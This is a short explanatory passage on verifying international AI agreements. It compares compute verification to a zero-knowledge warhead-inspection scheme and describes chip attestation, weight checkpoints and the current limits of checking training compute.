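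Arms control faced a similar problem, since inspectors have to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* in 2014. The host country prepares detectors that already contain the "negative" of a genuine warhead's neutron image. When inspectors expose a detector to a real warhead, the image and the negative add up to a uniform blank, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors choose at random which detector goes with which warhead, so a host that prepares a negative to match a fake risks having it paired with a real warhead. Shavit's scheme relies on the same kind of random choice.

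The analogy is also weaker because a warhead has one purpose, while a chip used to train a model today may be used to answer customers' questions tomorrow. Inspectors therefore have to establish what the chip was doing as well as that it exists. On the other hand, a leak from an AI developer may do less harm, because a training recipe may be worth little after a year or two, while a warhead design could be dangerous for decades.

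Parts of the scheme already exist. Nvidia's H100 and later chips each contain a unique key that can sign a statement of the software the chip is running, and developers already save copies of a model's weights during training in case a run fails. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that many of the technologies for checking AI development had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. No current law requires chips to store such hashes. For now, a government that wants to confirm a developer's training compute has to read the developer's documents, as the AI Office can, or send someone to inspect its machines.
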